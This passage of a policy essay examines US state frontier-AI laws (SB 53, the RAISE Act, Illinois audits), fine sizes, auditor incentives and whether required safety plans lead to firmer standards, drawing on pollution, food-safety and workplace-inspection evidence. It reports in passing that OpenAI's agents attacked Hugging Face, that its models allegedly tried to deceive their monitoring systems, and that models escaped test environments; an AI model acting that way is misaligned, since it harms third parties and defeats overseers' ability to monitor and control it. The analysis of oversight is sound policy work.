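The monitoring promise in the first row comes from the Preparedness Framework, which by July 2026 was not the document OpenAI used to comply with SB 53. To enforce the promise under SB 53, the state would have had to argue that this voluntary document was also binding, or find a similar promise in the compliance document. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it can argue that OpenAI misled people by publicly promising monitoring and not keeping that promise. Moving an ambitious promise into a voluntary document therefore protects a company less than it might hope.

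SB 53's reporting duty might not have helped either, because nobody has reported any injuries from the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models tried to deceive the systems monitoring them, but to rely on that, the state would have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

California's most important lawsuit over a frontier developer's safety practices currently relies on laws that don't require anyone to write a plan. OpenAI's framework matters in that lawsuit as evidence of what the company told the public. The state could still add a claim under SB 53 or bring a separate case.

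### Is a fine of $1 million enough?

A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, about the level Gallagher reported Anthropic was approaching in early 2026, takes in about $385 million a week. Suppose its framework requires a safety test that will take another week, and its managers are considering releasing the model without running the test.

If the new model raised sales by 5% and half of the extra revenue were profit, releasing it a week early would be worth about $9.6 million. If the attorney general had a one-in-four chance of discovering the breach and winning the maximum fine, the expected fine would be $250,000, so the company would gain about 38 times as much as it would expect to pay.

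The assumption about sales is a guess, so it is worth trying others:

| Increase in sales from the new model | Profit from releasing a week early | Violations needed to cancel the profit, if punishment is certain | Violations needed, if the chance is one in four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | $1 million | 1 | 4 |
| 5% | $9.6 million | 10 | 39 |
| 20% | $38 million | 39 | 154 |

A single maximum fine would deter an early release only if the release is minor and the company is sure to get caught. If revenue has grown since early 2026, the fine matters even less. The calculation also leaves out customers who would have gone to a rival during that week and stayed, and counting them would make an early release more valuable.

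The fine deters smaller companies more. A developer with revenue just above $500 million, the minimum for a large frontier developer, would make about $240,000 from the same early release. The expected fine is slightly higher, at $250,000, so the developer would do better to finish the test. A maximum fine based on a percentage of revenue, as in the EU, would avoid this difference.

### Reputation and court orders

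A company could also lose sales if its customers find out. Suppose a public scandal would cost the $20 billion developer 1% of a year's sales. At the same profit margin, it would lose $100 million in profit, or an expected $25 million given the one-in-four chance of discovery. This is more than the $9.6 million it would gain, so fear of a scandal could deter it even though the fine doesn't. Investors might also react. OpenAI was valued at $730 billion in early 2026, so a 0.1% fall would cost its owners $730 million.

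But customers will leave over a breach of a framework only if they notice it, understand it and have somewhere better to go. Few people who use a coding assistant will follow an argument about whether "high" cyber capability requires safeguards by itself or only in combination with autonomy. An attack on another company is much easier to understand. So reputation probably gives developers more reason to avoid visible disasters than to follow each step of a framework. And if every major developer has similar incidents, customers may see no point in switching.

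A court order could cost a company more than a fine. If a judge made the developer in the example delay its next model by four weeks, the developer would lose about $38 million. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, that loss would be just enough to cancel the gain from releasing one model a week early. A court order could also require a specific safeguard, such as better monitoring, which a fine can't do.

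Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices in question. With this remedy, the state doesn't have to guess in advance how large a penalty would be enough. But a company with a one-in-four chance of being caught would still expect to keep three-quarters of the gain, so only a further penalty would make the breach unprofitable. It would also be hard to work out how much of OpenAI's profit came from inadequate monitoring.

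### How many violations were there?

The penalty of $2,500 in California's lawsuit looks trivial next to SB 53's $1 million, but the state wants it for each violation and from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends on what the court counts. The table shows some possibilities, if both defendants had to pay for every violation:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
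| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole attack on Hugging Face | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each loss of control that OpenAI is said to have admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each hostile action in the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each customer who relied on a misleading statement (hypothetical) | 100,000 | $500 million |

A court might choose none of these, or reject the claims altogether. But how it counts violations could matter far more than the amount for each one.

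The same uncertainty affects SB 53. If a developer skips a required test before releasing a model, the state might count that as one violation, or as one for each day the model is available. Over 30 days, the maximum fine would be $1 million under the first reading and $30 million under the second. A $30 million fine would deter the developer in the example if it were certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught were one in four, the expected fine would be $7.5 million, which would not be enough to deter it.

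Companies also face lawsuits that don't depend on the attorney general. Four days before California sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX AI companies under the Unfair Competition Law. They are asking for a court order, not money. Watchdogs can't sue under SB 53, but the older Unfair Competition Law gives outsiders a possible way to act when they think a developer is operating unsafely and the state hasn't intervened.

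## Who checks, and how well do the checks work?

A developer has little reason to fear a fine or a lawsuit if nobody finds out that it broke its promises. An inspector can look for broken promises by reading the company's documents or by checking what its staff and models do. Reading documents takes much less work, which is the main reason paper compliance arises.

### How paper compliance arises

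Suppose a developer's framework requires staff to investigate every alert from the system that monitors its AI agents. An inspector could confirm in an hour that the company has a written procedure, a manager in charge, and a log in which staff have marked every alert "resolved". To find out whether staff really investigated the alerts, the inspector would have to reinvestigate some of them, which might take half a day each. If inspectors only read the log, busy staff will learn to fill it in and skip the investigations, even if nobody intends to deceive anyone.

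As with a certifier's sample of records, a few repeated investigations would probably reveal a common problem but miss a rare one.

Courts can make the problem worse. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) examines the many areas of US law in which a company faces less liability if it can show that it had an "effective" compliance programme. A company can easily copy the visible signs of such a programme, such as a code of conduct and training sessions, and judges have trouble telling whether it works, especially after something has gone wrong. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore get some protection from liability without changing its behaviour. Honest companies also pay for extra procedures, because they would look careless without them.

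Krawiec found little evidence that internal compliance programmes reduce misconduct, but doesn't claim that they never do, and thinks most managers sincerely want to obey the law. Although the state AI laws don't promise lower penalties to developers with good procedures, they excuse a false statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer could use a thick file of procedures to argue that its statement was reasonable.

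### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The strongest evidence on outside auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire private auditors, who measure their air and water pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Some of the rules were strict. For example, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

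But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years:

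- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at some of those plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions.

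Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particles such as soot and dust. The engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking too good to be true:

| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Engineers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
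| New rules | 39% | 14% |

If plants had been aiming to stay just under the limit, the engineers would have found the same cluster, so Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up data.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives, not from hiring better auditors.

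The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

The regulator's behaviour probably explains this pattern. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than 50% received a closure warning or lost their electricity in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed a plant's behaviour only if the regulator was likely to act on them.

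The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for false reports, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They introduced the new rules together, so they can't say how much each one mattered, although reported pollution jumped just when the accuracy bonuses began. The experiment lasted only two years, which may not be long enough for auditors and engineers to start colluding.

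### Do government inspections work?

In a similar test, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some businesses in dangerous industries to inspect between 1996 and 2006. Random selection avoids the problem of inspectors visiting businesses just after an unlucky year for injuries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine 2012), which is testimony to Congress, describes a study by Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson that compared 409 of these businesses with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen.

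Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, and the benefit seemed to last at least five years. The researchers used insurance claims instead of employers' injury logs because inspections often lead employers to record more of their injuries. They found no sign that inspections harmed the businesses, although their estimate for sales is too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8%.

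This is good evidence that inspections make workplaces safer, but it doesn't show that safety plans do, because the inspectors were enforcing all of California's workplace rules. The study covered only single-site businesses, which had 34 employees on average. It also didn't count improvements that businesses made because they feared an inspection, so the total benefit may be larger.

A factory inspector can often recognise a hazard on sight, such as a saw without a guard. At an AI company, an inspector would usually need to run tests to find a hazard, and experts might disagree about what the results meant.

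### A "superior" farm

In July 2011, a private auditor gave Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, a score of 96% and a "superior" rating. Within weeks, people who had eaten its cantaloupes were falling ill with *Listeria*, and at least 30 died. CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012) describes congressional investigators' findings.

The farm had hired the auditing company, Primus Labs, at its distributor's request, and Primus had passed the work to a subcontractor, according to Food Engineering, a trade magazine. After an audit in 2010, the subcontractor's president also suggested that the farm replace a cooling machine that reused its water. The farm bought second-hand equipment that had been used for potatoes and was hard to clean. The FDA later named that equipment as a probable cause of the outbreak.

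The auditor may have missed some hazards. *Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak*, a post on Bill Marler's blog, points out that the audit gave the farm ten out of ten for floors without standing water, but FDA found two months later that the building's design let water pool on the floor. The floor could have been dry on the day of the audit, but the design was presumably the same.

The auditor had seen the more important failure, which was that the farm had stopped adding disinfectant to its washing water, and noted it on the front page of the report. The farm still got a "superior" rating because the audit measured it against the industry's basic standards and ignored FDA's draft guidance. The subcontractor's president told investigators that "guidelines are opinions" while "regulations are law". The president of Primus said a firm that pushed its clients toward best practice would be "a rogue element".

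Primus passed 98.7% of the businesses it reviewed in 2010, according to Penn State Food Safety's *Revisiting third party food safety* (2012), so a customer could learn very little from a pass. The high rate doesn't by itself prove that Primus was lenient, since careful businesses may be more likely to seek an audit.

Random assignment and fixed fees might have led the auditor to score the floor more honestly, but they would not have made the farm disinfect its water, because the standard didn't require it.

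### The Illinois audit

The annual audit that Illinois will require from 2028 looks more like the old system in Gujarat than the new one:

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new rules | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| Can the fee depend on the result? | Yes, in practice | No, but accurate auditors earned more in the second year | No |
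| Does anyone repeat the auditor's work? | Not routinely | Yes, for 20% of readings | The act doesn't require it |
| What can happen to a dishonest auditor? | Disqualification | Lower pay or disqualification | The act sets no penalty |

The Illinois General Assembly included some protections. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor's report must disclose any conflicts of interest that the people who did the audit have.

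An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result will still want the same client next year. Suppose an audit costs $2 million, and a critical report raises the chance of losing the client from 10% to 60%. The report would then cost the auditor an expected $1 million in future fees. Illinois doesn't limit how many years a firm can audit the same developer, so in this respect its law is weaker than Gujarat's old system.

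Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028. This is a sensible way to find problems early, but it would also let a developer learn how strict an auditor is before hiring it for the official audit.

An auditor's reputation could offer some protection, since only a few firms are likely to have the skills and a scandal could ruin one. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors in a concentrated market have better incentives, but think recent American experience shows that this isn't enough without oversight.

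Illinois could copy much of the Gujarat reform. It already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the programme, so the legislature could add the auditors' fees to that charge and let the state choose the auditors. Picking a new auditor at random every year might be wasteful, because an auditor could need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this is a problem.

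### What the Illinois auditor can see

The auditor is entitled to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions would make it harder for a second expert to check the auditor's work.

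The act also doesn't clearly say that an auditor can test the models. In Gujarat, the engineers found false reports because they took their own samples. An AI auditor could similarly rerun a random selection of the developer's evaluations. If a developer reported 40 results for a model and 4 were wrong, an auditor who reran 8 would have a 61% chance of choosing at least one wrong result. An auditor who only read the developer's test reports might find none.

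### Was the plan followed, or was it good enough?

The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, describe any material departures, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for compliance have enough authority. The audit doesn't directly cover the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state, because that duty is in a different section of the act.

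The law firm Cooley expects AI auditors to verify the "actual effectiveness" of safeguards. That would be very useful, but the act doesn't require it. In the earlier example, the developer restricted its hacking model only if the model's success rate exceeded 95%. That developer would get a clean report, much as Jensen Farms did.

Better incentives for auditors would not be enough in Illinois, because the developer sets its own limit, whereas Gujarat's auditors could compare a plant's pollution with a legal one. Somebody would also need the authority to rule that the developer's limit is too high, as HSE can with an offshore safety case. Certification auditors lack that authority too.

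Vague frameworks also make auditing harder. If a developer promised "timely" investigations, the auditor has to decide what "timely" means, and an auditor who wants the developer to renew the contract has a reason to interpret it leniently.

### Who reads the results?

The state gets the same redacted copy of the audit report as the public. If officials ask for the original, the act lets the developer show them a redacted version. The developer chooses the redactions but must justify them. However, the act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so its drafters may have expected officials to obtain some. The attorney general could presumably demand one in a lawsuit.

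Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in court. These uses are one of the main benefits of an audit for the public, but they also give developers a reason to prefer auditors who write as little as possible. A developer that expected a very damaging report might skip the audit and risk the fine. But the attorney general would probably notice and might investigate the developer more closely.

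### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators already have more access than Illinois will require. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from the nonprofit METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

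OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors | Illinois audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
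| Does the law require it? | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| What can the outsiders examine? | Much of what employees can | Subjects within an agreed scope | Materials needed to check compliance |
| Can they say that the company's safety judgments are wrong? | Yes | Yes, within their scope | The act asks only about compliance |
| Who publishes the findings? | METR, with narrow redactions | The assessors, with redactions and possible delays | The developer, with redactions |

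METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic. In November, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought this was probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. It also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had published the report on time would have missed the problem.

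Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models rather than on observations, so METR's work may not have been the reason. But the timing suggests that a well-informed outsider can put pressure on a company without legal power.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it thought publication could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions are a serious limitation because readers largely have to trust METR's judgment.

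Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't send them away. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and could presumably end the arrangements. An evaluator might soften its criticism to keep its access, as an auditor might to keep a client. OpenAI's use of four organisations could reduce this risk if their scopes overlap, because each could notice what another had left out.

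### Do the states have enough staff?

Even an honest report is of little use unless officials can understand it and act on it. In New York, DIGIT, the new office in the Department of Financial Services, will receive incident reports and developers' summaries of catastrophic risk. It announced its first full-time hire on 21 September 2026, just over three months before the law takes effect. The hire, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

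In November, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act. The unit will also help other investigators in her office. She had chosen a lawyer to lead it and was still hiring staff, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Lawyers can check whether a framework covers all ten topics and whether a report arrived on time. New York will also need technical staff or outside experts to judge whether a test measures a model's hacking ability. The state would have to compete for these specialists with the companies it regulates, though money shouldn't be the main obstacle because large developers have to pay for the programme.

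James's office has also promoted a portal where tech workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development. This could be one of the easiest ways to learn what developers are doing, because an employee may already know, for example, that nobody at the company investigates its alerts.

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports, mainly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. It has experience coordinating responses to emergencies, but judging whether a developer's risk assessment is convincing is a very different job, and SB 53 doesn't require the office to test any models. Illinois has also given the work to its emergency management agency. California's attorney general can investigate with subpoenas, but in the OpenAI case the investigation began only after the attack.

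The states could share some of the work. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states securely exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. One state's specialists could then help another's, and officials could notice if a developer had described the same risk differently in different states. Officials would still be comparing documents that the developer wrote, so someone would also have to test the models.

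## Do required plans lead to firmer standards or replace them?

An auditor can check whether a developer followed its plan, but under the three US state laws nobody can hold the developer to a level of safety it didn't choose. That weakness may be temporary if the state learns enough from a planning law to write substantive standards later, an idea that could be called the stepping-stone hypothesis. Under the replacement hypothesis, the planning law takes the place of those standards because it removes the pressure to write them.

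### How a plan could become a standard

Before a state requires a particular safeguard, officials need to know whether it works and what it costs. They might learn both from a few years of frameworks, test results and incident reports. They might also find gaps in the law, for example if a serious incident turns out not to be reportable.

Published plans can also spread good practice. If four of five developers already pay outsiders to look for ways around their safeguards, a law requiring this would cost those four nothing extra. They might support it, because it would stop the fifth from saving money by skipping the testing.

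Courts can turn common practice into a duty too. In a negligence case, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care, and what other companies do is evidence of what is reasonable. If every other developer monitors its agents day and night, a developer that doesn't will have trouble defending itself. But following common practice doesn't always protect a company. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a US case from 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed the weather forecasts and lost their barges in a storm. Most tug owners didn't supply radios either, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be careless and still found the tugs at fault.

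### How a plan could take a standard's place

After a disaster, voters want the government to act. A planning law lets legislators say they have acted, on terms the industry will accept, and demand for stricter rules may then fade. For example, companies accepted the Massachusetts toxics law to avoid bans on many chemicals.

A planning law can also create a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it has taken certain steps. A company with that protection has less reason to do more than the steps require and a strong reason to oppose changing them.

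Companies' own practice can become the test of whether a plan is adequate. Suppose five developers block 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 40% of requests for help with hacking. If the law requires 80%, the last two have to improve. If the law instead requires "industry practice", and courts take this to mean the median developer's rate, the requirement also starts at 80%. But if that developer cuts back to 60%, the requirement falls to 60% as well.

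Stricter rules can follow a planning law even if the plans contributed nothing. For example, one disaster can lead to a planning law, and another a few years later can lead to a stricter one. Evidence for the stepping-stone hypothesis therefore has to include some sign that the plans helped bring about stricter rules, and evidence for the replacement hypothesis has to include some sign that they got in the way.

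### Meat and poultry

The US Department of Agriculture's 1996 meat rule contained both required plans and *Salmonella* limits. But a 2001 ruling, *Supreme Beef v. USDA*, weakened the limits by holding that the department's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) couldn't close a plant just for failing the *Salmonella* tests. FSIS had tried to withdraw its inspectors from a Texas company that ground beef. The court reasoned that the bacteria could have arrived in meat from the company's suppliers, so their presence didn't prove that conditions in the plant were insanitary.

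FSIS kept its limits and later tightened some of them, but mainly used them to decide which plants to inspect more closely and name publicly. In 2024 it proposed a much firmer rule that would have made it illegal to sell raw chicken with too much *Salmonella*, including a strain especially likely to make people ill. FSIS withdrew the proposal in April 2025.

Since then the department has moved back toward letting plants choose their methods. Plants in a pilot project for raw poultry can use either critical control points or "biomapping", which means testing at several stages of production to see where contamination rises and falls, according to The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026). The department may not have abandoned a limit, since the pilot could produce the data for a better one. But *Consumer Reports wants USDA to release information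 about Salmonella testing* (Beach, 2026) reports that the department now considers testing methods unsatisfactory that it had previously approved, because they produced false positives.

With *E. coli*, by contrast, the department banned the sale of ground beef containing the strain from the Jack in the Box outbreak in 1994, and in 2012 it extended the ban to six more strains. The original ban came two years before the planning rule, so the plans can't explain it, but the extension shows that the plans didn't stop the department from adding limits. Overall, the meat rule gives neither hypothesis much support. The court's reading of the law and the industry's opposition seem to have mattered more than anything in the plans.

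### Chemical plants

OSHA has barely changed its process safety standard since 1992, despite having good reasons to. In 2002, the Chemical Safety Board reviewed 167 serious reactive-chemical accidents and found that more than half involved chemicals that neither OSHA's standard nor EPA's rule covered. In 2013, after an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people, President Obama ordered agencies to modernise their rules. OSHA asked the public for ideas that year, consulted small businesses in 2016 and held a public meeting in 2022, but by 2025 it still hadn't proposed a new standard.

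This is evidence against the stepping-stone hypothesis, because investigators had exposed the gap and OSHA left it open. But OSHA is slow to issue any safety standard. Congress's auditors found in 2012 that it took more than seven years on average. The planning rule may have reduced the pressure for a stricter standard, or OSHA may have been unable to finish one.

California wrote its own standard for oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. The standard, which took effect in 2017, requires refineries to look for ways to remove hazards altogether and to adopt them as far as feasible. The state added a substantive standard to OSHA's planning method, much as the stepping-stone hypothesis predicts, though this change depended on a fire and a state government willing to act.

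EPA has tried to move in the same direction but has repeatedly reversed itself. The dispute is about "safer technology and alternatives analysis", in which a plant considers whether it could avoid a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, a water treatment plant might replace chlorine gas with bleach, which can't form a toxic cloud over the neighbourhood in the same way if a tank leaks.

| Year | What EPA did |
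| --- | --- |
| 2017 | Required refineries, chemical manufacturers and paper mills to analyse safer alternatives, but not to adopt them |
| 2019 | Repealed the requirement before plants had to comply |
| 2024 | Restored it, made some of the riskier plants adopt at least one safeguard, and gave plants until May 2027 |
| 2025 | Announced that it would reconsider the 2024 rule |

Each reversal followed a change of president. By late 2026, almost ten years after EPA first adopted the requirement, no plant had yet reached the federal deadline for meeting it. Most of this fight was over adding a subject to the plans, not setting a limit. If companies and their political allies will fight that hard over a duty to consider alternatives, a planning law may not make a substantive standard much easier to pass.

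### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed a much stronger AI bill before it passed a planning law. SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a model, keep the ability to shut the model down, and put reasonable safeguards in place before releasing it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a new agency, the Board of Frontier Models. Developers would have needed an outside audit every year from January 2026, and the attorney general could have seen the unredacted report on request, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill.

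Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the bill wasn't based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He then appointed a group of experts, whose report led to SB 53. The California Assembly called the new bill "much narrower" and "very light-touch".

SB 53 also lost some provisions before it passed. In the July 2025 version, critical safety incidents included any theft of a model's weights and a loss of control that damaged property. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. Under the final law, either event counts only if it causes death or injury.

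SB 53 did not clearly replace SB 1047, because SB 1047 had already been vetoed and the realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 may have been no law at all. New York is a clearer case of replacement. It repealed its ban on unreasonably risky models and adopted wording close to California's. If California hadn't had a planning law to copy, New York might have kept the ban or written a more precise one.

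Illinois, by contrast, then added an annual audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that advocates had wanted audits in California and New York but failed to get them. With the basic planning duty settled, they could concentrate on audits. OpenAI supported using the three states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard, which it called "reverse federalism".

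### After the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that the company wanted the law to make developers monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements.

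OpenAI said that its own new safeguards had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that has already paid for a safeguard gains if its rivals have to pay too, so the stepping-stone hypothesis predicts this kind of support. The same incentive is also a reason to be suspicious of it. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the rules could create a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he also thought they might be necessary. This effect would be weaker if the new duties kept SB 53's revenue threshold.

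In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including outside evaluators, independent checks on companies' frameworks and a "kill switch" for dangerous models. Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards. Developers would need independent tests throughout training and use. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. According to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), developers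 would have to report most incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and the emergency shutdown would involve several interventions rather than a single button.

New York is considering similar measures. Hochul said in September that the state could investigate kill switches, and its new AI office will recommend changes to the RAISE Act, as Spangler reports. In late October, two legislators introduced a "RAISE Act 2.0". It would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, even if they have no revenue, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). State-licensed examiners would evaluate the developers' safety practices and risk assessments.

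| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force) | California's November recommendations | RAISE Act 2.0 (proposed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside checks | Annual audit | None required | Independent tests throughout training and use | State-licensed examiners |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Developer must be able to shut it down | No requirement | Developer must be able to shut it down; state can order it | Attorney general can ask a court to restrict it |
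| Limit on danger | No unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm | Chosen by the developer | Baseline standards set by the state | State can limit computing power to reduce catastrophic risk |

California went from a new planning law to a proposal for state standards in less than 14 months, while OSHA has spent more than thirty years on the same step. But the planning law doesn't fully explain California's speed. The governor's office justified the recommendations mainly by citing dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their test environments. The public learned about the attack on Hugging Face from the companies involved, not from a report that SB 53 required. And legislators had already included audits and shutdown duties in SB 1047, before anyone had to write a plan.

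SB 53 probably helped the case for firmer standards. Once the law required developers to write frameworks, people could easily see that nobody checked them and ask why. Newsom's order calls for independent verification of those same frameworks.

None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026). Hochul says AI regulation will be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*, 2026).

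### Proposals to displace the state laws

Congress could end this process early by overriding state AI laws, as the White House recommended in March 2026. Gallagher notes that the White House proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards in their place. Overriding the laws without replacing them would fit neither hypothesis, because it would remove the plan requirements and any chance of building on them.

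The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House in July, would override state laws but keep much of their content. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If it passed, the states' planning laws would have served as a model for a national law, but states could no longer go further. That restriction would last three years if Congress kept the term that Roll Call reported in June.

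Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one.

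Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft bill would override laws such as California's SB 53 without ever letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. This bears directly on whether required plans replace firmer standards, because only Congress could make the rules stricter. SB 53 at least requires a state department to recommend updates every year.

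Some of this is defensible. A government that can block any model on its own authority could use that power to punish a company it dislikes, and making it prove its case in court protects against that. Hashim also thinks the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

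But the need for court approval doesn't explain why the department should be unable to set standards. If Congress passed that part unchanged, developers' plans and private evaluations would take the place of substantive standards until Congress acted again.

### Who should write the standards?

According to Gallagher, Dean Ball thinks SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules is arguably a strength and that technologists, not officials, should lead. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls required transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The attack on Hugging Face gives this argument some support, since a rule written in 2023 might well have required filters on user requests, and no user asked OpenAI's agents to attack anyone.

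OSHA's history supports it too. An agency that can't update a planning rule in thirty years probably couldn't update a list of required safeguards either, and an outdated list might do more harm than an outdated duty to plan.

Still, some requirements stay relevant longer than others. California, for example, is now proposing the shutdown duty that its legislature passed in 2024. A state could set firm rules for familiar problems like shutdown and leave less familiar risks to developers' plans. Coglianese and Lazer's advice to consider each part of a problem separately would suggest this approach.

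Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, accepts Ball's point that politicians shouldn't write technical standards, but doesn't think companies should either. In American accounting, a nonprofit called the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules, and a federal regulator oversees it. An AI equivalent could update its standards without waiting for a legislature. But it would need experts on frontier models, many of whom work for the developers or might want to.

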